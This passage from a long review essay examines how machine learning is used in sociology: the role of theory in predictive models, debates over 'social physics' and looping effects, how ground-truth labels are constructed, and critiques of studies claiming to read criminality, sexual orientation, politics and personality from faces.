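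In a second experiment they had several LLMs write application essays. A classifier trained on the real essays labelled between 74 and 90 percent of the LLMs' essays as written by applicants with a college-educated parent, compared with 51 percent of the real applicants. The classifier was not very accurate and the LLMs are now old, but a researcher who used such essays in a study of class would have introduced a confound without noticing.

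### From a model to a theory

Radford and Joseph distinguish three questions about opaque models that people often treat as one. They use "interpretability" for what the model has learned and how well, "explainability" for why it learned this, and "theory-building" for what its results add to knowledge about society. Suppose a model predicts votes from tweets. An interpretation might be that it gives the word "hunting" a large weight toward a Republican vote. To explain this, researchers would need to find out what about hunters, or about the people in this dataset, produces the correlation. To build a theory, they might propose that political conflict turns hobbies into signs of party identity, and then look for the same process with other hobbies and in other countries.

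Software can display a model's weights, but researchers still need to know what to look for. On one theory, race is a bundle of separate elements, including skin colour, accent and hairstyle. Researchers who accept this theory would examine an image model's response to skin colour separately from its response to hairstyle. A bias tied to hairstyle may reflect cultural norms in the training data, while a bias tied to skin colour may arise because the data include too few dark-skinned people. In a study of characters in novels, researchers hypothesised in advance which two characters should resemble each other more than either resembles a third character, then judged their models by whether they reproduced those similarities.

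Radford and Joseph warn that people who start from the model's output alone are likely to produce "folk theory", an explanation that appeals to common sense and seems to fit. There is always a result to explain, because every model produces some output and some model always performs best. Common-sense explanations of these results often repeat familiar myths and prejudices. Watts makes a similar complaint about stories that make sense afterwards. As a safeguard, Radford and Joseph recommend working out beforehand what existing theories imply about the results, and what a new or revised theory would imply instead. They cite Laura Nelson's study of feminist groups in New York and Chicago as a good example of this approach.

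Theory also helps researchers judge where else a result will hold. They can test a model of unemployment built from European phone records on records from Algeria, but if it fails there, they cannot tell from the score why it failed or whether it would work in Mexico. Radford and Joseph follow the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci in objecting to the use of Twitter as a stand-in for all social media. People tend to associate with others like themselves on any platform, but they may share a profession with their contacts on Twitter and a family with those on Facebook. They also behave differently in front of different audiences. A researcher who understands this has some idea which findings about Twitter are likely to hold on Facebook.

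The last step is to keep the model small. Methods such as the lasso can do this automatically, but if two features carry much the same information, the program may keep either one more or less arbitrarily, so dropping education and keeping income does not show that education is irrelevant. It may also keep 1,000 of 10,000 features when 50 would do. Radford and Joseph suggest starting with the few variables that should matter most according to theory, which gives researchers a strong baseline, and then checking whether the rest improve the predictions. In the contest among 160 teams, a baseline with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

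### Why no inference is free of theory

Some scientists try to avoid theory because they think it introduces bias. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, call this the theory-free ideal. They find it in several recent studies that read character from faces, but the ideal is much older. Francis Galton, a pioneer of eugenics, wanted to gather as many facts as possible without any theory that might prejudice how people saw them.

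Andrews and colleagues answer that people always make assumptions when they collect and label data. Somebody decides which people to include, what to record about them and which categories to use. If annotators supply the labels, the model learns to predict the annotators' judgments, including their biases.

They also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, mathematical results about what any program can learn from examples. Suppose researchers know three yes-or-no facts about each voter, namely whether they live in the countryside, are over 50 and go to church. This makes eight types of voter. Assume that everyone of the same type votes the same way, and that the training data cover six of the types. Four rules then fit the data perfectly, because each of the two unseen types could vote either Republican or Democrat. A program that predicts "Republican" for both gets both right under one rule,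 one right under two rules, and neither right under the last. Its average accuracy is 50 percent, and any other pair of predictions has the same average. In general, if $F$ is the set of all yes-or-no rules that fit the training data and $\text{Acc}(A, f)$ is the accuracy of method $A$ on the unseen types when rule $f$ is true,

$$\frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \text{Acc}(A, f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

A method can therefore beat guessing only if some rules are more likely than others and the method favours those rules. Computer scientists call this built-in preference an inductive bias, and a model "free of bias" in this sense could learn nothing.

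But the theorems prove less than Radford and Joseph need. Andrews and colleagues count any prior commitment about the thing under study as theory. Assuming that similar people usually vote alike would be enough to make a prediction for the two unseen types, and many programs build in a similar assumption. A researcher who only wants good predictions may need only such all-purpose assumptions and no political science.

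Doing without theory is harder when researchers interpret a pattern. Andrews and colleagues draw on Richard Lewontin, a biologist who criticized the misuse of correlation methods in the 1970s. He argued that correlation has no content of its own about the world, so any claim about the world "must come from the content imported into the analysis". One correlation method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of several variables that varies most from case to case. Suppose an analyst applies it to survey answers about taxes, immigration and religion, and calls the resulting sum "conservatism". The high scorers might instead be people who tend to agree with any statement, and the arithmetic would be the same.

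A pattern found again in held-out data can still arise from the way people collected the data, and even a genuine regularity in the world usually has several possible causes. Andrews and colleagues accept that the patterns theory-free methods find are there, but they mention a study of hot baths and heart health that did not control for socioeconomic status. If richer people bathe more and also have healthier hearts, the correlation will turn up in new samples too, even if baths do nothing for the heart.

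### When theories mislead or predict badly

Theory can also lead researchers to overlook things. Andrews and colleagues give examples of preconceptions that held medicine back, though they use them to make a different point. Biologists studying tissue repair neglected menstruation for a long time, although the lining of the womb regularly breaks down and grows back. Researchers studied heart attack symptoms mostly in men, and doctors are more likely to miss heart attacks in women. In both cases, researchers treated the male body as representative of the human body. Someone with fewer preconceptions might have noticed the omission sooner.

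Andrews and colleagues argue that a researcher who leaves a theory unstated still relies on it, and that nobody then scrutinises it. This argument seems to fit the medical cases, where the assumption did harm because hardly anyone stated it. It fits less well with COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. According to Jacobs and Wallach, its developers drew on several criminological theories, yet they defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Using theory did not stop them from confusing arrests with crimes. They also needed to check whether their measure captured reoffending, which is a separate task from choosing a theory.

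Radford and Joseph themselves propose countering blind spots by using several theories, preferably competing ones, at every step. If two theories of partisanship lead to different labels, a researcher can train a model on each set and report where the results differ. That should make it harder to pick a convenient theory afterwards, but it takes more work, and the researcher still has to decide which theories to include.

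Existing theories may also predict poorly. *Friend or Foe* (2021) reviews models of how people decide which identity to apply to someone. For instance, an observer who sees a doctor scold somebody might guess that the person is a patient or a nurse. The review describes Affect Control Theory and its later statistical version as the only quantitative sociological model its authors know of that makes general predictions of this kind. Although the theory's definition helped annotators agree about identities, the review judges the theory unreliable at predicting them, which its developers did not design it to do.

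Radford and Joseph treat a weakness like this as something to work on. They cite a study of stereotypes in tweets that built a model to match Affect Control Theory and then added components from cognitive psychology. The additions suggested that the theory's account of stereotypes was incomplete. This answer is reasonable when a theory is precise enough to turn into a model. If *Friend or Foe* is right that only one sociological theory makes such predictions about identity, many others will need a lot of work before anyone can test them this way.

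Radford and Joseph accept that some problems are purely computational, and that accuracy may be all that matters when, say, a program locates a consenting person from WiFi signals. They also say that researchers can use theory without giving up performance. In one study they cite, researchers adjusted a language model's representation of words to reflect the idea that people of similar social status use similar language, and its predictions improved. But Radford and Joseph chose their examples to illustrate the argument, and they report no experiment comparing teams that used social theory with teams that did not, on the same data. Such an experiment would show how often theory improves a model and how often it only makes the results easier to explain.

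## The case that society has no fixed laws to find

Watts wants sociologists to test theories on new cases, and Radford and Joseph want theory to guide every step of modelling. Both proposals need social patterns that last long enough to test. In August 2026 the journal *Sociologica* published a debate in which several sociologists doubted that such patterns amount to laws. In *Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn?*, Marres (2026) introduced the debate by suggesting that researchers can either model the study of society on physics and use numbers to look for basic patterns, or treat society as different from nature and interpret what people mean by their actions.

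### Comte, Quetelet and "social physics"

The French philosopher Auguste Comte thought that social life obeys "invariable laws", and he called the science of finding them social physics. For him, a law stated which events regularly follow or resemble one another, not their ultimate causes. In 1835 the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet used Comte's term for his own project. Quetelet had noticed that the numbers of crimes, suicides and marriages barely changed from year to year, and he summed up a population by its "average man", from whom individuals deviate. Comte was so annoyed that he invented the word "sociology" for his own science. According to *Machine Demons* (Pardo-Guerra, 2026), Comte had no objection to statistics, but he thought that regularities do not become a science until a theory organises them.

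Pardo-Guerra sees the same gap in machine learning. A model might predict incarceration rates from neighbourhood characteristics. This is a regularity, but researchers often write as though those characteristics cause people to be imprisoned. Pardo-Guerra calls this "a Comtean relation dressed in Laplacian clothing", after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined a being that could calculate the future from the position of every particle and the forces acting on it. The comparison with Comte is slightly generous to machine learning, since Comte wanted a theory around his regularities. Pardo-Guerra also compares the patterns in such models to Quetelet's average man, which is stable but explains nothing.

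The complaint fits many predictive studies, but it does not show that society lacks laws. Watts and his co-authors also separate forecasts from causes, and people confuse the two in medicine as well. Pardo-Guerra probably also exaggerates how many researchers believe in anything like Laplace's being. He quotes Matthew Salganik, who helped run the prediction contest among 160 teams, as saying that failed forecasts should make researchers study "our ability — and inability — to predict the future", so Salganik is unlikely to expect perfect forecasts.

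### People who react to their categories

Pardo-Guerra has three further arguments, and the strongest comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking. People may change when somebody classifies them, unlike an object's mass, which stays the same when a physicist measures it. Hacking's *Making Up People* (2006), in the London Review of Books, called people "moving targets because our investigations interact with them, and change them". Experts define a kind of person, the people they classify learn about the definition and adjust their behaviour, and the experts then have to revise the definition. Hacking named this the looping effect. His *Kinds of People* (2007) listed the cases he had studied, including multiple personality in the 1980s, autism, obesity and the poverty line. He even found a loop behind the suicide statistics of Quetelet's century, when officials who classified people's motives helped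 to create practices such as the suicide note.

Machine-learning models can set off loops too. Social media users have developed "algospeak", coded wording that gets past moderation software. A model trained on last year's posts to recognise forbidden topics will miss some of this year's, because people have changed their wording in response to models like it.

Pardo-Guerra applies the argument to class and race. A person's salary, food and taste in films each reveal only part of their class. The British and American censuses classify race differently, and being seen as a member of some race means different things in Brazil and France. He concludes that better data cannot solve the problem, because people partly create these categories by using them. Looping seems more serious than differences between countries, because researchers can build a separate model for each country but can't collect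 data on how people will react to a category next year.

### Data that depend on their setting

Pardo-Guerra next argues that data are "indexical", meaning that their sense depends on the circumstances, as the sense of "here" depends on where the speaker is. He imagines a machine that prints random characters until it happens to produce a revolutionary article in social science. A reader might find the sentences reasonable but would not see that the article was revolutionary, because that depends on what other scientists know and how they come to interpret it. Likewise, researchers can learn no more about why people wrote social media posts from a billion posts than from a thousand, and the larger set probably mixes more situations together.

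Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, finds the same dependence in the labels that models learn from. Engineers call a set of labels the "ground truth" when they treat it as correct for training or testing. Jaton describes how making one involves choosing what problem to solve, which data to collect, and how to label them. One of his examples is a photograph from a public dataset of 32,203 images used to train face-detection programs. One person drew boxes around the faces, and two others checked them. Each box was recorded as four numbers giving its position and size. A program that learns from this dataset can only learn to find what its annotators counted as a face.

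Methods that look for patterns without labels still depend on such choices. Jaton examined four prize-winning papers on "unsupervised" image processing, and all four used labelled datasets to show that their methods worked. In another study he discusses, researchers who ran a topic model on data from Facebook users had to decide how to clean the data, how many topics to ask for and what each topic meant. Jaton's *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, extends the point to generative AI. For example, developers relied on 40 contractors when training a version of GPT-3, an early LLM, to suit human preferences, and warned that these people did not represent all the model's users.

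The choices matter more when the concept is vague. For *Ground Truth Tracings (GTT)*, Kang (2023) interviewed people who build voice analysis software and examined a system that predicts from a job candidate's voice whether they will fit into a team. To train such a system, somebody has to turn "fit" into a label, perhaps a manager's rating. The same employee might suit one manager and irritate another, but the label records a single answer. Kang concludes that the system is unlikely to work as well as advertised.

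Pardo-Guerra infers from this research that an algorithm cannot correct the social judgments in its labels, because researchers score it against those same judgments. This is true of the algorithm, but the researchers can still compare the labels with other evidence, as Jacobs and Wallach recommend, and replace the ones that fail.

### Information and knowledge

Pardo-Guerra's last argument is that computers process information, which is not the same as knowledge. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon defined the information in a message by how improbable the message is. If its probability is $p$, it carries

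$$I = -\log_2 p$$

bits. The result of a fair coin toss has a probability of one half and carries one bit, whether the toss decides who washes up or who wins a tied election. Shannon left meaning out on purpose, because engineers can transmit a message without understanding it. For Pardo-Guerra, knowledge is something a community holds together. Its members decide which claims to trust and what a result means for everything else they believe, and he thinks no sequence of signs can contain all that. He therefore regards the output of an LLM as a prompt for theoretical work and denies that it is a theoretical contribution in itself.

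This argument proves less than the one about looping. Physicists also have to interpret and accept what their detectors record, so the need to do this does not separate society from nature. And a community's role in accepting an idea does not determine who or what can come up with it. Pardo-Guerra allows that computation could bring a real break with the past if it yields new concepts, communities able to validate them and mechanisms behind the patterns.

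### Two kinds of complexity

Many physicists who study society would agree that it is complex, but Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) argue in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI* that the word has two meanings. In systems complexity, simple parts, such as the ants in an anthill, interact and produce behaviour that nobody could work out from the parts alone. Scientists who study it want to simplify by finding the few rules that produce the pattern. In anthropological complexity, what people do has many shifting and ambiguous meanings, and every attempt to define them uncovers something new. Anthropologists who study it want to show that the world is richer than people assume.

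The economist Thomas Schelling's simplified model of segregation places households from two groups on a grid, and a household moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even when every household has only a slight preference for its own group, the moves add up to sharp segregation. Törnberg and Uitermark accept the model as a useful thought experiment. But it takes the two groups and their preferences as given, which a study of a real city would have to explain, and it omits property and state power.

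Törnberg and Uitermark conclude that there can be no social laws in the strong sense. Their main argument is that people are reflexive, meaning that they can observe their own society and act on what they see. Unlike birds in a flock, people can read research about themselves, as voters do when they read polls. People who learn of a regularity can undo it, and nations and markets exist only as long as people believe in them.

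But people who could undo a regularity together may be unable to do so separately. In Schelling's model, a household that understood the process would still face the same neighbours and the same choice about whether to move. The pattern would break only if many households, or a government, acted on that knowledge.

### When a program codes the texts

In *Interpretivism and AI*, Friese (2026) worries about researchers who describe automated methods as interpretation. Her example is grounded theory, a method from the 1960s for building a theory from interviews and other material. Researchers go through a transcript line by line and give each passage a code that describes what the person is doing. They then compare codes, write notes and move back and forth between the data and possible explanations. Suppose a nurse says, "I stopped telling my manager when I was ill." A grounded theorist might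 code this as "hiding illness from a superior" and look for other things that nurses hide. A program that counts words would record one mention of illness.

Laura Nelson, whose study of feminist groups Radford and Joseph praise, has developed a "computational grounded theory" that uses automated text analysis. Nelson says that grounded theory has always tried to "measure meaning". Friese, who trained in grounded theory, doesn't recognise this description. She argues that the computational version relies on content analysis, a separate method that counts things in texts, and that it pursues the goals of natural science while being presented as interpretation. Marres summarises the danger as "grounded theory in name only".

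Friese's objection concerns what a method can find, and she does not argue that Nelson's results are wrong. Nelson also has some claim to the name "grounded theory". By Friese's account, Barney Glaser, one of its two founders, saw coding as a way to discover social processes and was closer to natural science than the other founder, Anselm Strauss. Friese does not reject counting either. She praises a project in which Marres and others studied YouTube videos of people testing self-driving cars. They analysed a few videos by hand, then used software on a much larger set, and examined how YouTube's systems had affected their results.

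Qualitative researchers elsewhere are also divided. After some of them published an open letter against using generative AI in reflexive qualitative research, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, answered that a complete rejection would isolate the field. (The first author is a different Friese.)

### Whether generative AI could model meaning

Some critics of social physics have hopes for LLMs. Castelle (2026), in *Is Language Social Action?*, points out that agents in older computer simulations of society trade, cooperate or move house, but he has never seen them speak. Their programmers gave them a short list of choices. An LLM chooses each piece of a sentence from about 100,000 options, so an agent that runs on one can say things nobody has said before. Castelle suggests that such agents may demonstrate what some anthropologists have long argued, that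 people use language to act on one another and not merely to report decisions they have already made.

Törnberg and Uitermark hope that simulated people who can argue about a norm or reinterpret it will force modellers to take meaning seriously. But they worry that it is hard to trace why an LLM agent acted as it did, and that the agents may simply act out findings from the social science in their training data. Simulated conversations also leave out the institutions and inequalities that shape real ones.

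Castelle has his own doubts, because the agents have no bodies and do not keep learning from each interaction. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject the common assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. *Large Models of What?* (2024) goes further, arguing that no dataset can capture language completely, because language is a way of acting that involves a body, other participants and something at stake for the speaker. It uses algospeak as an example. Even if that is correct, a model that isn't a speaker in the human sense might still help researchers study what speakers mean. Whether simulated societies resemble real ones is a separate question that requires experiments.

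### Three replies, and what they leave standing

Natural scientists also have to construct their categories. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74 percent accuracy. When its makers merged these into five broader types, a new model reached 92 percent on the same pixels. Neither set is the true one, and the better choice depends on what the people planning a landing need to know. Some natural kinds also change when people intervene, as bacteria do when they evolve resistance to antibiotics. So the research on ground truths does not show that society cannot be studied scientifically. Looping is still a difference, because people can change in response to learning how they are classified, which bacteria cannot do.

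Some social regularities also last a long time. Pardo-Guerra says that race, class and gender still predict how people's lives turn out and that the theories about them "have hardly budged". He offers this as evidence that machine learning has not transformed sociology, but it also counts against the idea that social categories are too unstable to study. Törnberg and Uitermark accept that rules about how organisms change with size apply reasonably well to cities, because people live in physical space. But a lasting pattern need not be a fixed law. Incumbents' success in American elections, for instance, depends partly on legislation, which can be changed.

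Researchers can also put the loop into the model. Marres notes that cyberneticians, who study systems that regulate themselves, have long represented reflexivity as feedback. Suppose 70 percent of a town would vote if nobody published a forecast, but a high forecast persuades some people that they can stay at home. If the published forecast is $F$ percent, let the turnout be

$$T(F) = 70 - 0.25\,(F - 50)$$

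A forecaster who ignores how people will react to the forecast publishes 70, and turnout is 65. One who allows for the reaction looks for a forecast that will still be true after people have read it, so that $T(F) = F$. That forecast is 66, which is correct even though people react to it.

But the forecaster has to know the 0.25, which describes how people react now. If a party starts warning its supporters against complacency, or voters lose faith in forecasts, the number will change. If it rises to 0.5, a forecast of 66 produces a turnout of 62. The forecaster could model that change, but the new model would have its own numbers, which could also change.

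Yee (2025), in *The Limits of Machine Learning Models of Misinformation*, reaches a similar view about software that detects misinformation. Communities change their standards for what counts as misinformation, so a larger but fixed set of training examples is not enough, and Yee prefers to keep collecting new ones. This can keep a model useful, but the need for it suggests that the model has not found a permanent rule.

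The replies refute the claim that measuring and predicting society is hopeless. They do not refute the narrower claim that a social regularity holds for particular people under particular conditions and may end when those people learn about it. Held-out cases from the same survey cannot reveal this, because everyone answered under the same conditions. Researchers need cases from later years, including some from after the finding was published if people have heard about it.

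A theory may outlast the correlation that led to it. Suppose tweets about hunting predict Republican votes because political conflict has turned hobbies into signs of party identity. Some Democrats may then take up hunting to defy the stereotype, which would weaken the correlation. A model that learned only the correlation would become less accurate, but a researcher who has the mechanism right could predict that reaction and look for it.

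## What accurate face-reading models show

Faces, like tweets, can predict votes for several reasons. Since 2016, researchers have trained models to predict criminality, sexual orientation, politics and personality from photographs, and have reported success on people who were not in the training data. Andrews and colleagues call this work a revival of physiognomy. They accept that the models found patterns that hold in new photographs, but reject the claims about character and biology that researchers have drawn from those patterns.

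### Criminality in identity photographs

In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on identity photographs of Chinese men. According to Andrews and colleagues, the dataset had fewer than 2,000 photographs, each labeled by whether the man had a criminal record. The network classified 89.5 percent of the faces correctly. Wu and Zhang wrote that they had expected to refute physiognomy but had found "strong empirical evidence" that a program can infer criminality from a face. They also said their method was free of human bias, a claim typical of the theory-free ideal.

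Identity photographs keep the camera and lighting much the same, but people still choose their clothes and expression. Wu and Zhang published three photographs of criminals and three of other men. The criminals looked older and glum and seemed to be wearing black T-shirts, while the other men were younger, smiled and wore jackets with white collars. Six pictures are too few to establish what the rest looked like, but they suggest how a network could separate the groups without using face shape. Clothes and grooming also reflect income, which is closely related to whom the police arrest and the courts convict.

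A test on held-out photographs checks for overfitting, so Andrews and colleagues go too far when they add that nobody can rule it out with so few photographs. A confound is harder to catch, because if the criminals dress differently in the training photographs, they probably also dress differently in the held-out ones, and the test score stays high.

Wu and Zhang later accused critics who imagined the method in practical use of the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how rare the thing to be detected is. Suppose that 5 percent of people are offenders. A model flags 80 percent of the offenders, which is its sensitivity, and clears 80 percent of everyone else, which is its specificity. Among 1,000 people there are 50 offenders, and the model flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 others. Of the 230 people it flags, only 40 are offenders:

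$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.20 \times 0.95} = \frac{40}{230} \approx 0.17$$

A test set with equal numbers of offenders and others would hide the problem, because 80 percent of the people flagged in it would be offenders. The people the model flags are still more than three times as likely as average to be offenders, but police who treated all 230 as suspects would be wrong about 190 of them.

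### Dating profiles and the hormone theory

Wang and Kosinski used about 35,000 photographs of white Americans and took the labels for sexual orientation from dating profiles. Their model distinguished gay from straight people with an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women, while human judges reached only 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women. A second model used only the positions of points on the face. With just the outline of the face, it reached 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women.

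People can't easily change the outline of their face, so Wang and Kosinski took this result as evidence for the prenatal hormone theory. According to this theory, unusual exposure to sex hormones in the womb makes people more likely to be gay and gives them faces less typical of their sex. The first version of their paper said the results provided "strong support" for the theory. After the journal's editors intervened, the published version said only that the results were consistent with it. The results are also consistent with other explanations.

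Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov asked 8,000 Americans about their habits and found that gay and straight people differed in how often they wore glasses, make-up or a beard. For women, the answers to eight yes-or-no questions predicted sexual orientation with an AUC of 0.70, about the same as Wang and Kosinski's network achieved with a photograph. They also pointed out that the apparent outline of a face depends on the camera angle. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. In the average faces that Wang and Kosinski published, the nostrils of straight men and gay women are more visible, which suggests that these groups took their pictures from lower down.

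Wang and Kosinski also trained a network to tell men from women, and it rated gay men's faces as more feminine than straight men's. Andrews and colleagues call this circular, because any model that can separate gay from straight faces must find some difference between them. But the result wasn't guaranteed, since gay men's faces could have looked more masculine instead. The more serious weakness is that a network trained to recognise women may respond to plucked eyebrows or a raised camera as well as to bone structure.

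Andrews and colleagues also cite a 1991 study in which 52 percent of gay men's identical twin brothers were gay, compared with 22 percent of fraternal twin brothers. Both kinds of twins share a womb, so hormones in the womb cannot be the only cause. A version of the theory in which hormones are one cause among several is consistent with this evidence.

### A replication with blurred faces

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018) repeated the experiment with 20,910 new dating-site photographs, this time from many countries. The network's AUC was 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women, so orientation was again predictable, but this time more so for women. Leuner then blurred each face into a grid of 25 coloured squares, which removes the shape of the eyes, nose and jaw. A model trained on these grids still reached 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women. (The thesis's summary gives these AUCs as percentages.)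 A model using only facial shape did no better, at 0.62 and 0.72.

Brighter faces or pinker lipstick might explain some of this, but so might the source of the photographs. All the straight people's photographs came from one dating site. About nine in ten of the gay people's photographs that Leuner downloaded came from two other sites, one for gay men and one for gay women. Leuner mentions that sites may compress images differently. If so, the models may have partly learned to recognise the website, which would be a form of leakage.

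The replication also weakens the argument based on the outline of the face. In Leuner's data, the outline was among the least informative parts, and the eyes were the most informative. But the result doesn't depend only on glasses or beards. When Leuner balanced the men's photographs so that half of each group had facial hair, the AUC stayed at 0.67, and balancing for glasses gave the same figure.

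The evidence on head angle conflicts. Andrews and colleagues say that head tilt and camera angle gave the strongest signal in Wang and Kosinski's photographs. Leuner concluded that head pose was not correlated with sexual orientation. But Leuner had excluded photographs taken at steep angles, and most of the correlations in the remaining photographs were statistically significant, though small. The largest was 0.16, for how far men tilted their heads sideways. If tilt follows a bell curve in both groups, a correlation of this size would give an AUC of about 0.59 on its own, compared with 0.68 for the whole network. Head angle therefore probably accounts for some of the signal in Leuner's photographs, but not most of it. To find out whether it mattered more in Wang and Kosinski's photographs, someone would have to measure it the same way in both sets.

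### Politics in a laboratory

After their orientation study was criticised, Kosinski and Wang tried to remove the confounds in a new study with Khambatta. *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2023; published in a psychology journal in 2024) used photographs of 591 people, mostly students, recruited at a private university. The participants wore black T-shirts, took off their jewellery, shaved, and wiped off their make-up until a fresh wipe came away clean. They pulled back their hair, kept a neutral expression and held their chin at a right angle to the body. Each participant's label was a political score based on five questions about their voting and views.

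A facial recognition network turned each photograph into 256 numbers, and a regression trained on everyone else used these numbers to predict each person's political score. After the researchers removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.22, equivalent to a holdout R² of about 0.05. Kosinski and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between job interviews and later success at work, which is 0.20.

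They also report that human raters did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.21. This was the highest of 15 results, which averaged the guesses of one to 15 raters per face, and it came from 11 raters on 145 faces. A single rater's guesses correlated at 0.02, and so did the average of 13 raters on the 59 faces that had that many. The evidence that people can judge politics from these faces is therefore weak.

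In a better test, the model predicted the party of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians from their official photographs, with a correlation of 0.13. The prediction held in all three countries, so the original result is unlikely to have been luck. But this test is open to the same objection that Kosinski and colleagues had raised against earlier studies of politicians, that voters may prefer candidates who look the part.

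The researchers conclude that stable facial features are associated with politics, and suggest three possible explanations, all consistent with a correlation of 0.22. A person's face may affect their psychology, for example if people treat someone with a large jaw as dominant and that person becomes so. Psychology may also affect the face through diet, sunlight or habitual expressions. Or genes, hormones or social background may affect both.

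Andrews and colleagues think head angle is still the best explanation. In the average faces, the liberals had smaller chins and lower noses and lips, which is how a face looks when the head tips forward, and few 19-year-olds can hold their chin at exactly 90 degrees. Their case relies partly on a heat map of the areas that mattered to the model, which they describe as highlighting the eyebrows, nostrils, outer lip and edge of the jaw. The original paper's description of the map includes the eyebrows and mouth corners but not the jaw.

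Kosinski and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They replied that head angle correlates with politics at only about 0.10 even in ordinary photographs, where nobody controls it, and they recommended three-dimensional scans for future work. Angle is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the effect is only 0.22, so even a small confound could account for a good part of it. Ancestry is another possible confound. The researchers recorded ethnicity only as Caucasian or not, which they admit is simplistic. The effect was still 0.22 among Caucasian participants alone, but people whose families came from different parts of Europe may still differ in both their faces and their politics.

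### The personality and pay of MBA graduates

The largest of these studies, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2026), is a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. It estimates the personalities of about 96,000 MBA graduates from their LinkedIn photographs and reports that these estimates, called the "Photo Big 5", predict school rank, pay and career moves. The detailed figures here come from a draft with the same title (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 96,909 graduates of the top 110 American programmes.

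The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists usually measure them with a questionnaire, but none of the graduates took one. Guenzel and colleagues instead used a model that Kachur and colleagues had trained on volunteers who answered a questionnaire and uploaded pictures of themselves. In a test, the model's scores correlated with people's own answers at between 0.14 and 0.36, so the two measures shared between 2 and 13 percent of their variance. Guenzel and colleagues consider this comparable to the agreement between people's ratings of themselves and their coworkers' ratings of them, which ranges from 0.30 to 0.41.

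The pay figures are estimates too. Revelio Labs, which supplied the data, estimates each person's pay from their job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. Two colleagues who match on all of these would get the same figure even if one had negotiated a much higher salary. The study can therefore show that people with certain faces hold jobs that usually pay more, but not that they earn more than others in the same job.

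The researchers fitted a regression of estimated pay on the five scores and used it to rank people by how "desirable" their scores were. They then compared the predicted pay of the top and bottom fifths.

| What the model adjusts for | Pay gap, men | Pay gap, women |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| + race | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| + attractiveness and features of the photograph | 4.6% | 8.6% |
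| + age at graduation | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| + business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| + occupation | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The men's gap falls by more than half once the model adjusts for attractiveness and features of the photograph, such as glasses, smiling and blur. Much of the raw gap may therefore come from how people look in their picture, though outgoing people may also smile more. Guenzel and colleagues point out that the gap left after adjusting for business school is larger than the 3.5 percent gap between Black and white men in the same model. For women, the Black–white gap is larger, at 7.3 percent.

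Comparing the top and bottom fifths exaggerates weak effects, because a regression on the same people's pay determines which scores count as desirable. Among 217 women from top business schools, the draft reports a gap of 15.5 percent even though none of the five traits was statistically significant. The gaps in the table come from much larger samples and are too big to be due to chance alone. The gaps in pay growth over the next five years, 2.2 percent for men and 2.4 percent for women, are less convincing because, judging by the draft's standard errors, random scores would produce gaps of about that size.

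The scores also explain very little of the variation between people. Used alone, they account for 0.1 percent of the variance in men's school rank and 1.2 percent in women's. Guenzel and colleagues reply that such regressions usually explain little, and that employers still pay attention to school rank, which also explains little.

### Whether the scores measure personality

*We're Doing AI Phrenology Again*, an article on the technology news site Gizmodo, raised the more basic objection that the researchers had apparently made no independent effort to check whether the scores were accurate for the people in the LinkedIn photographs.

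Guenzel and colleagues do offer indirect evidence. For 273 people, they also had a business school directory photograph taken an average of eight years earlier, and the two photographs gave similar scores. The scores had little correlation with grades or test results, so they are not just a measure of academic ability. The results also resemble those of earlier questionnaire studies. In both, for example, conscientious people do better in education.

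The similarity between old and new photographs is evidence of reliability but only weak evidence of construct validity, because face shape and skin colour also last for decades, and a person who could afford a good photographer at 28 probably still can at 36. The resemblance to earlier studies is better evidence, but the resemblance is only partial. Agreeableness was associated with a better school for men and a worse one for women, and the earlier studies also disagreed about that trait.

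The draft also raises doubts about discriminant validity. The Big Five are supposed to be largely separate traits, but the men's photo scores for extraversion correlate at 0.70 with conscientiousness and 0.74 with openness. For women, extraversion and conscientiousness correlate at only 0.03. It seems unlikely that outgoing men are so much more conscientious than shy men when women show no such pattern. The men's scores probably reflect, in part, some single feature of their faces or photographs.

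The researchers suggest that genes, hormones and other people's reactions may link faces to personality, and leave others to establish the mechanism. That would be reasonable if they claimed only to have found a correlation, but they conclude that the results highlight "the critical role of non-cognitive skills in shaping career outcomes". This follows only if the scores predict pay because they measure personality. Employers also see faces, and if recruiters prefer certain ones, as judges may when they see a defendant's mug shot, the scores will predict pay even if they contain no information about personality.

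The 2026 version also reports that people earn more when the traits inferred from their photo match the demands of their occupation. This would be surprising if the scores were pure noise, but recruiters may also favour applicants who look like their idea of a salesperson or an accountant. The finding therefore does not show which of the two explanations is right.

Guenzel and colleagues say they do not advocate using the method to screen applicants. They call such screening statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form" and say it would be hard to justify even among candidates of the same race and sex. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary*, Guenzel defended the research as a way to study personality on a large scale, but warned that employers who used the method could overlook personal growth that does not show on someone's face. Gizmodo criticized the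 researchers for demonstrating a technique they considered discriminatory.

### Whether a robust pattern must reflect something real

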